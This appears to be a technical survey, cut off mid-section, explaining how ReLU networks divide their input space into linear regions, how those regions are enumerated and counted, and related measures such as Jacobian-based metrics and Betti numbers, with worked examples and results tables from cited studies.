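# Why the Geometry of a Neural Network's Input Space Is Hard to Analyse at Scale

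## Three ways to describe how a network divides and bends its input space

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. A network that sorts photographs, for example, takes in the brightness of every pixel and puts out a score for each category. A network's *input space* is the set of all inputs it could receive, where each input is a point and each number in the input is a dimension. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) uses the example of a network that tells Egyptian cats from tabby cats in photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. Each photograph is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The network also assigns a breed to every other point in that space, though most of them look like static.

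Researchers describe the geometry of an input space in three main ways. They divide the space into pieces on which the network is a linear function, they measure how far the output moves when the input moves a little, or they count the holes and separate parts in the shapes formed by the data or by the inputs of one class. For a network with two inputs and a handful of neurons, a person can work out all three by hand. For a network with thousands of inputs and billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the calculations require too much computing power, or it becomes unclear what their results mean.

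### Linear regions

Most of the theory concerns one kind of artificial neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant to get a sum z, and outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This rule is called the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. A *ReLU network* is a stack of layers of these neurons, followed by a last layer that only forms weighted sums. A neuron is on if its output is positive and off if its output is 0. An input's *activation pattern* is the list of which neurons are on and which are off for that input.

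For all inputs that share an activation pattern, the same neurons pass on their sums unchanged and the rest output zero, so the whole network computes a single affine function, Ax + c, with one matrix A and one vector c. A *linear region* is the set of inputs that share an activation pattern. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) uses this definition, but *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) found six definitions in use that do not always give the same count.

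A small example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three neurons whose sums are x₁, x₂ and 1 − x₁ − x₂. The neurons' outputs are h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the network returns two numbers, 2h₁ + h₂ and h₂ + h₃. Each neuron switches along a straight line in the plane, and the three lines enclose a triangle. The complete map of this network fits in a table.

| Neurons on | Where | First output | Second output |
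|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 (the triangle) | 2x₁ + x₂ | 1 − x₁ |
| 1, 2 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 2x₁ + x₂ | x₂ |
| 1, 3 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | 2x₁ | 1 − x₁ − x₂ |
| 2, 3 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₂ | 1 − x₁ |
| 1 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 2x₁ | 0 |
| 2 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₂ | x₂ |
| 3 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 1 − x₁ − x₂ |

Three neurons have eight possible on-off settings, but only seven occur here, because turning all three off would require x₁ and x₂ to be zero or negative and their sum to be at least 1. By a theorem Zaslavsky published in 1975, n hyperplanes (flat boundaries, which are lines when there are two inputs) cut a d-dimensional space into at most $\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$ pieces, which is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 for three lines in a plane. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) applies the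 theorem to ReLU networks with one layer of neurons, which reach the limit exactly when their hyperplanes are in general position, meaning that a small shift would not change the count. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals 2ⁿ and every on-off setting can occur, so a single layer of 100 neurons with at least 100 inputs can have about 10³⁰ regions.

A second layer is more complicated because its neurons receive h₁, h₂ and h₃, not x₁ and x₂. For example, a second-layer neuron with the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2 switches along the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 where only neurons 1 and 2 are on, along x₁ = 2 where only neuron 1 is on, and along x₂ = −1 where only neurons 1 and 3 are on. Its full boundary is a hexagon around the triangle, with a corner wherever it crosses a first-layer line. Balestriero and colleagues describe a later layer's hyperplane as folding each time it meets a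 boundary from an earlier layer. The hexagon cuts each of the six regions outside the triangle in two, so the network now has 13 regions instead of seven.

Inside any one first-layer region, the second-layer boundaries are straight, so three second-layer neurons cut it into at most 7 pieces. With 7 first-layer regions, a quick estimate of the maximum is 7 × 7 = 49 pieces. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, give 49 as the theoretical maximum for a network of this size. It is a valid upper bound, but no such network reaches it. In the region where only neuron 1 is on, the second layer receives (x₁, 0, 0). Its boundaries there don't depend on x₂, so they are all vertical lines, and three parallel lines make at most 4 pieces.

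Four of the regions in the table pass on two dimensions and three pass on only one, which gives 4 × 7 + 3 × 4 = 40. Reversing some neurons, so that they are on where they were off, lowers the total to 37 or 34. Serra and colleagues prove a general bound that accounts for how many neurons are on before each layer, and it is also 40 here. They show that their bounds are exact for networks with a single layer and for networks with a single input. This network has two layers and two inputs, so its true maximum may be lower than 40. Their proof relies on the fact that later layers cannot recover a dimension, such as x₂, once the first layer has dropped it.

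*Region enumeration* is the task of listing every region, with its boundaries and its affine function. Computer scientists consider a method quick if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as finding a solution to any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It is *#P-hard* (read "sharp-P-hard") if it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of any such puzzle. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves NP-hard or #P-hard problems quickly in every case. These labels describe the worst case, so a hard problem can still have many easy instances, such as the seven-row table.

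### Stretching

A region map gives the network's output everywhere, while the *Jacobian*, J, describes only how strongly the output reacts to a small change at one particular input. J is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, with one row per output and one column per input. Multiplying J by a small input step v gives the resulting output step, Jv. Inside a linear region, J is the matrix A of that region's affine function.

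At a point of the example where neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off, the outputs are 2x₁ + x₂ and x₂, and so

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^{\top}J=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix JᵀJ is the *pullback metric*. It gives the squared distance that the output moves for an input step v, because vᵀJᵀJv = ‖Jv‖². A step of length 1 along x₁ gives a squared distance of 4, so the output moves by 2. A step of length 1 along x₂ gives 2, so the output moves by about 1.4. The diagonal step (1, −1) also gives 2, which equals its own squared length, so its length doesn't change.

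The numbers change as soon as the input crosses the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 into the triangle. The second output is now 1 − x₁, a unit step along x₁ moves the output by about 2.2, and a unit step along x₂ moves it by exactly 1. The metric of a ReLU network is constant inside each region and can jump at the border, whereas in a network with smooth neurons it varies gradually. The metric can be summarised by $\sqrt{\det(J^{\top}J)}$, the factor by which the network magnifies small areas, which is 2 on the outer side of that line and 1 inside the triangle. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) pull the metric back from a network's hidden layers instead of its final output. They report that training raises this factor near the surfaces where the classification changes.

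Where only neuron 1 is on, the factor is 0, because a step along x₂ doesn't change the output. Mathematicians call such a metric degenerate, and in large networks these metrics are usually degenerate. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (Bond, Özlü and colleagues, 2026) studies how sensitive various outputs are to the internal features of image networks. One of the networks outputs nine numbers that describe a camera's position, orientation and field of view, so at most nine independent directions among its many features can change the output at first order.

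Plain JᵀJ also counts every output as equally important. An analyst who wants a different measure can supply an output metric H, a matrix that defines distance between outputs, and use JᵀHJ instead. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that this is a modelling choice. In the camera network, they tried an H that respects the geometry of rotations, and it barely changed the ranking of which parts of the image mattered most (rank correlation 0.995), though that is one test on one network.

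The metric has two limits. It is local, which means it gives lengths only for tiny steps from one input. Comparing two distant inputs requires adding up such lengths along paths between them and looking for the shortest path. The metric is also large. For the cat photographs it would have 4,096 × 4,096 entries, nearly 17 million, at every point, and for a typical feature map in the work of Bond and colleagues it would have about 40 billion. Instead of storing it, they compute products such as Jv, one direction at a time, and look for the few directions that account for most of the sensitivity.

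### Holes, surfaces and dimension

Topology studies the properties of a shape that stretching and bending do not change. Some of these properties are counts called *Betti numbers*. The zeroth Betti number is the number of separate parts, the first is the number of loops that enclose a hole, the second is the number of hollow cavities, and the series continues into higher dimensions. *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations* (2022) lists the standard cases: 1 and 1 for a circle; 1, 0 and 1 for the surface of a sphere; and 1, 2 and 1 for the surface of a doughnut, which has one loop through the hole and one around the tube. *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020) uses these counts to measure complexity, so a shape with larger Betti numbers is considered more complicated.

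Suppose a classifier assigns an input to class A when the second-layer neuron from the worked example is on, and to class B when it is off. Class A is then the plane with a hexagonal hole in it, with Betti numbers 1 and 1, and class B is a solid hexagon, with Betti numbers 1 and 0. A hexagon ten times larger, or a badly dented one, would give the same four numbers. The numbers are therefore robust, but they do not measure where a class lies or how big it is. A finite set of data points has no loops, so researchers use *persistent homology*, which finds holes in a cloud of points and records the range of scales over which each hole lasts.

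Data are usually assumed to form *manifolds*, which are smooth curved surfaces, of any dimension, that look flat up close, as the ground does to someone standing on the Earth. For example, if a camera takes pictures of 64 by 64 pixels while a cup makes one full turn on a turntable, the pictures trace a closed curve through a space of 4,096 dimensions. The *ambient dimension* of these data is 4,096, the number of coordinates used to describe each picture. Their *intrinsic dimension* is 1, because a single number, the angle of the cup, is enough to specify any point on the curve.

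The manifold hypothesis is the idea that real data roughly follow this pattern, with few intrinsic dimensions inside a large ambient space. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) adopts it as a working assumption. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) writes the pullback metric in the manifold's own m coordinates, as a matrix with m rows and m columns. For the turntable, that matrix is one number instead of 17 million. This approach requires knowing the coordinates, which is easy for a turntable but much harder for photographs of cats in general.

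### Text as points

A language model has to convert a sentence into a list of numbers. It first splits the text into *tokens*, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often words or parts of words. It then replaces each token with an *embedding*, a vector that the model learned for that token during training. Su and Liu write a text of N tokens as a matrix with N rows, one embedding per row. With embeddings of 768 numbers, the size used in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (2026), a ten-token sentence becomes a point in a space of 7,680 dimensions.

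This space differs from the space of photographs in two ways. First, a photograph with one pixel made slightly brighter is still a photograph, but a point slightly away from the embedding of "cat" generally corresponds to no token at all. Second, current language models are mostly transformers, whose layers mix information between tokens through a step called attention. Su and Liu point out that attention relies on a smooth function, softmax, so the standard methods for counting linear regions do not apply to it directly.

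### Why describe a network this way

The more familiar way to explain a network is to say what its neurons stand for. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of neurons for which this fails. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 reacts to both dog noses and metal poles. One in the language model GPT2-Medium reacts to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Combinations of neurons often have a cleaner meaning, but that meaning can change with the size of the activations. When the team scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, keeping their proportions the same, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

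Linear regions avoid the naming problem because we can record where a neuron switches without deciding what it stands for. Every input falls in exactly one region with exactly one affine function, so the regions give what Black and colleagues call "a complete description of the input-output map". The Jacobian and the pullback metric also need no labels, since we get them by differentiating the function. However, activation patterns depend on the particular network and not only on the function it computes, so two networks can produce the same output for every input and still divide the space differently.

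A description of a network can be faithful but too long to understand. The seven-row table explains its network because someone can read all of it, which would be impossible with 10³⁰ rows. Black and colleagues admit that studying regions has not yet led them to features that can be understood separately, and they are not sure whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

### Four views

Researchers who want to *map everything*, such as Balestriero and colleagues, study the division into linear regions and build algorithms that list or draw it. Stargalla and colleagues provide the main support for the view that *the full map is impossible* in practice by proving that counting regions is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Others *measure locally*, computing a Jacobian or a metric near chosen inputs. Still others *start from a behaviour*, a specified kind of output on a specified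 kind of input, such as refusing a request or breaking a line at the right place, and look for whatever inside the network produces it, without surveying the input space. Much of the disagreement is about facts. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that the average number of regions in a randomly initialised network has an upper bound that does not depend on depth, but this does not settle how far trained networks stay below the worst case. Researchers also disagree about whether transformers have regions worth counting, whether persistent homology is computationally feasible, and whether a low intrinsic dimension keeps the number of samples manageable. They disagree about whether a *slice*, usually a plane through two or three chosen inputs, is typical of the rest of the space, and whether the gaps between tokens are worth describing geometrically.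 They also disagree about purpose, since an accurate measurement can still leave unexplained why a model refused one request and granted the next.

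## The case for mapping every linear region exactly

Researchers who want to map every region start from an equation. Let Ω be the set of a ReLU network's linear regions, and let A_ω and c_ω be the matrix and vector of the affine function on region ω. Then the network is

$$f(x)=\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}(A_\omega x+c_\omega)\,\mathbb{1}_{\{x\in\omega\}},$$

where the last factor is 1 if x lies in ω and 0 if it doesn't, so only one term counts for any input. Balestriero and colleagues call a function of this kind an affine spline, and they call its regions tiles. The right-hand side is not an approximation. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, see this as a striking benefit of the spline view, because whatever they learn about the regions and their affine functions holds for the network itself.

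A complete map would also remove the need for sampling. Suppose an engineer wants to know the highest "cat" score that a classifier gives to any image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The score is an affine function on each region, so its maximum there is routine to calculate. The engineer could do this for every region and take the largest result, whereas testing a million images would only show that the maximum is at least as high as the best score among them. Balestriero and LeCun had the more basic worry that researchers were estimating the properties of whole partitions from random samples or from two- and three-dimensional slices, and that nobody knew how accurate those estimates were.

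A map of the regions makes explicit how many there are, which of them touch, and how many separate parts the boundary between two classes has. Nobody can read these off from the network's weights, although the weights also describe the network completely and take up much less space than a list of regions.

### Cutting the space layer by layer

*Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024) describes a general procedure for enumerating regions layer by layer. Its main tool is the *linear program*, the problem of finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities or, among such points, one that maximises a linear quantity. Standard software solves linear programs efficiently, even with hundreds of variables.

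In the example network, the first-layer neurons have the sums x₁, x₂ and 1 − x₁ − x₂. Each on-off setting of the three neurons gives three inequalities. If only neuron 1 is on, they are x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. A linear program finds a point that satisfies them, such as (3, −1), so this region exists. No point satisfies the inequalities for the setting with all three neurons off, so the procedure drops it and keeps the other seven.

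The next step is to work out what the second layer does on each surviving piece. Let W₁ and b₁ be the weights and constants of the first layer, and W₂ and b₂ those of the second. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each first-layer neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. On that piece, the second layer's sums are

$$W_2DW_1x+W_2Db_1+b_2.$$

This is again affine in x, so each second-layer neuron adds at most one flat boundary within the piece. For the neuron with the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2, the formula gives x₁ − 2 where only neuron 1 is on, so the neuron splits that piece. Inside the triangle the formula gives −1 everywhere, so the triangle stays whole. Repeating this for all seven pieces gives the network's 13 regions, and a third layer would cut each of those in turn.

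From the second layer on, Drammis and colleagues add one neuron at a time, because trying every on-off setting of a layer on every piece would waste time on settings that mostly fail. They keep one known point for each piece. That point lies on one side of the new neuron's boundary, so the piece must have a part on that side, and a single linear program checks whether it also has a part on the other. For the first layer they try every setting, because nearly all of them occur when a network has at least as many inputs as first-layer neurons. Balestriero and LeCun use a similar recursive algorithm. If a neuron's hyperplane misses the current region, the algorithm moves on to the next neuron, and if the hyperplane cuts the region, the algorithm follows both parts.

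Later cuts can divide a piece but never remove it, so every piece that passes a test contains at least one region of the finished map. The one-neuron-at-a-time search therefore has no dead ends, and it needs at most one linear program per neuron for each finished region. For a network with L hidden layers, Drammis and colleagues put the expected amount of computing at

$$O\big(L\cdot n_{\max}\cdot \mathrm{lp}\cdot R\big),$$

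where n_max is the number of neurons in the widest layer, lp is the time for the largest linear program and R is the number of regions. The O means "at most a constant multiple of". The first three factors grow only moderately with the size of the network, so R decides the running time. A cleverer algorithm could make each region cheaper, but any method that writes out every region needs at least one step for each.

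### How large the maps have become

In 2018 Serra and colleagues reported the first exact counts for trained networks. They gave an optimisation program one yes-or-no variable per neuron, with linear constraints tying each variable to the neuron's output, and had it count the combinations that some input can produce. They trained ten networks for each way of dividing 22 neurons between two hidden layers, all to classify images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The median counting time was about 450,000 times as long for networks with 19 neurons in the first layer and 3 in the second as for networks with 1 in the first and 21 in the second. A single neuron in the first layer makes all later boundaries parallel, so there are few regions to count.

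Drammis and colleagues went further by using 99 parallel worker processes to list their networks' regions. They trained the networks to sort images from EMNIST, an extension of MNIST, into 15 classes. Each network had two hidden layers of equal width, with 11, 13 or 15 neurons per layer, and the images had 196, 441 or 784 pixels. They trained three networks for each of the nine combinations of layer width and image size.

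The running time rose in proportion to the number of regions, as the formula predicts. Adding two neurons to each layer multiplied both by about ten. The four extra neurons multiply the number of possible on-off settings by 16, so a tenfold rise in regions is not far below the maximum. Increasing the image size had a smaller effect. These networks already had many more inputs than neurons, so the number of neurons was the main limit on the number of regions.

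The largest enumerations had over a hundred million regions, which to the team's knowledge nobody had managed before. For one network with 15 neurons per layer and 441 pixels, the work was split into 32,768 tasks, one for each on-off setting of the first layer. Each task took 43 seconds on average, for a total of about 390 hours of computing, or four hours with 99 workers. If the tenfold growth for every two neurons added per layer continued, a network with 25 neurons per layer would take 100,000 times as long, or about 45 years on the same machines. Adding machines helps only a little. On the smallest networks, 99 workers were about a hundred times faster than one, but at this rate of growth a hundredfold speed-up allows only four more neurons per layer. Drammis and colleagues would like to analyse networks such as AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, which has thousands of neurons per layer,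 but they expect this to require approximate counting.

They also used the finished lists to study the networks. The tasks that took much longer than others came from first-layer regions where many neurons were on, which leave the second layer more dimensions to cut. Networks with more regions were also more accurate, on both training images and new ones. But those networks also had more neurons, so the comparison can't show that the extra regions caused the higher accuracy.

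In another experiment, the team arranged 24 neurons in one, two or three layers. The number of regions again correlated with accuracy, and the single layer did best. But a first layer of 24 neurons has three times as many connections to the 784 pixels as a first layer of 8, so the number of weights could explain the result just as well.

### What sampling misses

An exact list also provides a standard for judging methods that need less computation. Balestriero and LeCun generated random networks with one hidden layer and listed their regions. They then gave random sampling the same amount of computing time and counted how many of the regions it found.

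| Inputs | Neurons | Regions on the exact list | Regions found by sampling | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 1,107 | 866 | 78% |
| 4 | 128 | 4,271 | 3,288 | 77% |
| 8 | 64 | 8,396 | 2,875 | 34% |
| 8 | 128 | 386,566 | 136,748 | 35% |

With two inputs, sampling found almost every region. It does worse as the number of inputs grows, because the chance of hitting a region is proportional to its volume and high-dimensional partitions have many tiny regions. A region that fills a millionth of the space takes a million random points on average to hit. Balestriero and LeCun conclude that sampling finds large regions efficiently, but that the computation needed to find small ones grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They advise against using it to estimate quantities such as the volume of the smallest region.

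These counts presumably cover only a bounded part of the input space, since uniform sampling requires one. By Zaslavsky's theorem, 64 hyperplanes in general position cut all of a four-dimensional space into 679,121 regions, far more than 1,107. Whether the missing regions matter depends on the question. Tiny regions have little effect on a network's average behaviour over the sampled space, but a guarantee that no input produces a certain output has to cover them too.

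### How the regions fit together

A list of activation patterns doesn't always show which regions touch, so it is not quite a full map. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions of ReLU* (Masden, 2022) proves that two networks can have the same set of patterns even though their regions fit together differently and their decision boundaries have different topology. To solve this, Masden starts from the corners where boundaries meet and gives every neuron a sign at each corner: + if its sum is positive, − if it is negative, and 0 if the corner lies on the neuron's boundary.

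In the example network, the corners of the triangle have the signs (0, 0, +), (+, 0, 0) and (0, +, 0). Replacing each 0 by + or − gives the four regions that meet at a corner. The three corners give twelve regions, and removing repetitions leaves exactly the seven regions of the first-layer map. Masden proves that, for all but a negligible set of networks, the signs at the corners determine the whole arrangement, including the edges and faces of every dimension. The method also avoids a common problem with rounding errors, which is having to decide whether a very small number is really zero. The algorithm finds each corner by intersecting particular boundaries, so the signs for those boundaries are already known to be 0.

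Masden used this method to compute exact Betti numbers for the decision boundaries of random, untrained networks with two to four inputs, using 50 networks of each design. Most boundaries consisted of a single unbounded piece. Boundaries had at most three unbounded pieces in networks with one hidden layer and up to 12 in networks with two. The running time is polynomial in the number of neurons but exponential in the number of inputs, so Masden expects the method to handle only low-dimensional slices of larger networks in practice.

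Another way to find which regions touch is to move from each region to its neighbours. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, start from the region containing any one input and write down one inequality per neuron. Not every inequality defines a side of the region. For example, in the region where only neuron 1 is on, x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 already imply x₁ ≥ 1, so x₁ > 0 adds nothing.

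To test an inequality, they loosen it slightly and use a linear program to check whether any point now lies beyond the old limit. If so, the inequality is a real side of the region, and switching that neuron's state gives the region across it. They add each new region to a queue and continue until the queue is empty. The amount of computation is again proportional to the number of regions, and each region requires one linear program per neuron. Unlike the layer-by-layer method, the walk has to store every region it has visited, but it produces a graph of neighbouring regions and, if stopped early, still gives a connected part of the map.

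Gaines and Bi prove that in a network with d inputs, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever the network's width and depth. Their proof adds one neuron at a time. Suppose the map has R regions and F faces, where a face is a flat piece of boundary between two regions. Each face adds one neighbour to each of the two regions it separates, so the average is 2F/R.

Suppose the new neuron's boundary consists of r flat pieces, which meet at s places. Each piece splits a region, so R rises by r. The pieces are r new faces, and the boundary also cuts s old faces in two, so F rises by r + s. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the space, so s is at most (d − 1)r by the same theorem for d − 1 dimensions. Therefore F rises by at most dr when R rises by r, and F never exceeds dR.

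In the example, adding the hexagon raises the number of regions from 7 to 13 and the number of faces from 9 to 21. The average number of neighbours rises from about 2.6 to 3.2, and the limit for two inputs is 4.

So storing the graph of neighbours takes at most d links per region on average. The theorem is most informative for networks with few inputs and many neurons. With 784 inputs, the limit is an average of 1,568 neighbours per region, but a region of a network with 30 neurons can't have more than 30 neighbours anyway.

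Their other theorem concerns the graph's *diameter*, the number of boundaries one must cross to get between the two regions furthest apart. For a network with ℓ hidden layers of at most m neurons, the diameter is at most (m + 1)^ℓ, regardless of the number of inputs. This is because the network has only one input along a straight line between two points, the position on the line, and Serra and colleagues prove that a one-input network of this size has at most (m + 1)^ℓ regions.

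Gaines and Bi checked both theorems on small networks trained on artificial data. For networks with 16 neurons in every hidden layer, they found these averages over repeated runs:

| Hidden layers | Regions, 4 inputs | Regions, 5 inputs | Neighbours, 4 inputs | Neighbours, 5 inputs | Estimated diameter, 4 inputs | Estimated diameter, 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 6,885 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
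| 2 | 42,243 | 269,000 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 41.1 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 1.78 million | 7.8 | 9.8 | 57.7 | 57.4 |
| 4 | 624,000 | 5.03 million | 7.9 | 9.8 | 76.4 | 70.9 |

With four layers, adding a fifth input multiplied the number of regions by eight but left the diameter about the same. The theoretical limit on the diameter in that case, 17⁴ = 83,521, is very loose. The diameter estimates are also rough. For a network with one layer they are about 23, but the true diameter can't be more than 16, because a straight line crosses each of the 16 hyperplanes at most once.

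Gaines and Bi suggest counting crossings to measure how far a new input is from the training data. Earlier work counted the neurons whose on-off state differs between two inputs, which misses cases where the path between them has to cross the same folded boundary several times.

Neither theorem limits the number of regions, which is why Gaines and Bi still call the exact calculation "intractable for most networks". The completed maps are of networks with either few neurons or few inputs. Drammis and colleagues mapped networks with hundreds of inputs but at most 30 neurons, which allow only about a billion on-off settings. The networks in the table had up to 64 neurons but only four or five inputs, so most on-off settings never occurred. A network with many inputs and many neurons has neither of these limits on its number of regions. The survey of algorithms by Stargalla and colleagues, which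 extends to 2026, includes newer methods that handle networks with skip connections, where a layer's input bypasses the layer, or that join regions into larger connected pieces. These methods cover more kinds of network and more definitions of a region, but they still have to list the regions.

Gaines and Bi simplified two of their three real-data problems by mapping only the networks' last layers. For MNIST, they mapped the last three layers, which had eight neurons each and took five hidden features as input instead of the pixels, and the walk reached every region. For CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, they mapped the last two layers, which had 64 neurons each and took ten features as input. They stopped that walk after 8 million regions because completing it was infeasible. They also had to stop early on the third problem, where they mapped a whole network with 128 neurons that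 predicted Californian house prices from only eight inputs.

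## The case that a complete region map is out of reach

Gaines and Bi stopped their walk through the regions of an image classifier's last two layers after 8 million. There could have been many more. By Zaslavsky's formula, a layer of 64 neurons with ten input features can have up to about 184 billion regions, and the next layer can divide those further.

### How many regions a network can have

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. For a single layer of 1,000 neurons that reads all of them, the formula gives

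$$\sum_{j=0}^{784}\binom{1000}{j}\approx 2^{1000}\approx 10^{301}.$$

If the sum ran up to j = 1,000, it would equal 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the number of on-off settings of 1,000 neurons. The missing terms would add very little to the total, because the binomial coefficients are largest near j = 500. Fewer than one setting in 10⁷⁰ fails to occur. A computer that had listed a trillion regions per second since the Big Bang would have listed fewer than 10³⁰ by now.

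Ordinary random networks reach the formula's maximum. Wang pointed out in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks* (2022) that sufficiently random weights and constants put a layer's hyperplanes in general position with probability 1. A random layer of this size therefore has all 10³⁰¹ regions.

Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image, are an exception. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the hyperplanes of these layers are usually not in general position, and derived an exact formula for the maximum number of regions of one such layer. For example, three filters that each cover two neighbouring pixels fit in two positions on a row of three pixels, which makes six neurons. Zaslavsky's formula gives an upper bound of 42 regions for six neurons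 with three inputs, but the exact maximum here is 40. The three neurons that cover the first two pixels have boundaries that don't depend on the third pixel, so those three planes cannot meet in a single point, which removes one region. The three neurons that cover the last two pixels remove another for the same reason.

Extra layers can multiply the number of regions by folding the input space. Suppose a layer receives one number x between 0 and 1 and has two neurons with the sums 2x and 4x − 2. The difference of their outputs, h₁ − h₂, rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. The inputs x and 1 − x give the same value, so the layer has in effect folded the interval in half. If the next layer folds this value again, there are four linear pieces. Ten such layers use 20 neurons and make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons cuts a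 line into at most 21.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* extends this to d inputs by dividing each layer's neurons into d groups, one for each input. In a layer of n neurons, each group has ⌊n/d⌋ neurons (n/d rounded down) and folds its own coordinate into that many segments. Together the groups cut part of the input space into ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ boxes and map every box onto the same cube. Any boundary that a later layer draws inside the cube then appears in every box. A network with L hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L, all at least d, can therefore have at least

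$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L-1}\left\lfloor\frac{n_i}{d}\right\rfloor^{d}\right)\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n_L}{j}$$

regions. With two inputs and three layers of ten neurons, each of the first two layers contributes a factor of 5² = 25 and the last contributes 56, for a total of 35,000. A single layer of 30 neurons with two inputs has at most 466.

For 784 inputs and layers of 1,000 neurons, ⌊1000/784⌋ is 1, so the formula shows no gain from depth. A sharper count in the proof also uses the 216 neurons left over in each layer. These neurons fold 216 of the inputs in half, so each layer before the last multiplies the number of regions by 2²¹⁶, or about 10⁶⁵.

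Depth can also lower the maximum number of regions. Serra and colleagues prove that if a network has at least as many inputs as neurons, putting all the neurons in one layer allows more regions than dividing them equally among several. Wang found a similar pattern in some networks with random weights. For example, two layers of n neurons have more regions on average than n layers of two neurons if n is at least 9 and there are at least n inputs.

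The folding networks have carefully chosen weights, but a small enough change to those weights leaves at least as many regions, because every region has some volume. Random weights therefore have some chance, though perhaps a minute one, of producing a network with that many regions. Networks with a single region also exist, and Hanin and Rolnick (2019) note in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that where most practical networks fall between these extremes is a separate question.

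### Six definitions of a region

Nobody can list 10³⁰¹ regions, but Zaslavsky's formula can count them with very little computation. Stargalla and colleagues asked whether some method could quickly count the regions of any given network. They first had to establish how other researchers defined a region, and they found six definitions.

They illustrate the definitions with a network that has two inputs, x and y. The first-layer neurons have the sums x, y and −y and the outputs h₁, h₂ and h₃. The second-layer neurons have the sums −h₁ + h₂ − h₃, h₂ and h₃, and the network returns the first of their outputs minus the second plus the third. The network therefore computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), which is 0 where x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, −x where 0 ≤ x ≤ y, and −y everywhere else.

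| Kind of region | What counts as one region | Number in this network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | An activation region with the full dimension of the input space | 5 |
| Convex region | One piece of a division into as few convex pieces as possible, with an affine function on each | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest possible connected open set on which the function is affine | 3 |
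| Closed connected region | The same for closed sets of full dimension | 3 |
| Affine region | A largest possible set of full dimension on which the function is affine, connected or not | 3 |

Two of the seven activation patterns occur only on the line y = 0, one on each side of the origin. Their activation regions have no area, which leaves five proper ones. Three of these compute the same function, −y, and together span 225 degrees around the origin. A convex piece can't span that angle, so covering the three takes two convex pieces, which makes four pieces including the other two regions. If the pieces need not be convex, one is enough to cover the three, and the total falls to three.

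The last three definitions give the same count here, but they can differ. The function max(0, x) + max(0, −y) − max(0, x − y) is 0 on two opposite quarters of the plane that touch only at the origin. These quarters count as two open connected regions but one closed connected region, because the closed sets include the origin. If a function of one input is 0, rises, and then returns to 0 and stays there, its two flat ends don't touch. They count as two closed connected regions but one affine region. For any network, the counts never increase down the table.

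The first two counts depend on how the network is built, while the other four depend only on the function it computes. Serra and colleagues' program counted activation regions, whereas Gaines and Bi use proper activation regions. Confusing the definitions has led to errors. According to Stargalla and colleagues, an algorithm Wang designed for closed connected regions works instead for open connected ones, once a small correction is made. The conference version of their own paper contained a false statement about open connected regions, which ChatGPT flagged during proofreading.

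### Counting with one hidden layer

Checking whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region is easy. Under the first two definitions, the network has more than one exactly when at least one neuron depends on the input, and under the other four, exactly when the network's function bends somewhere.

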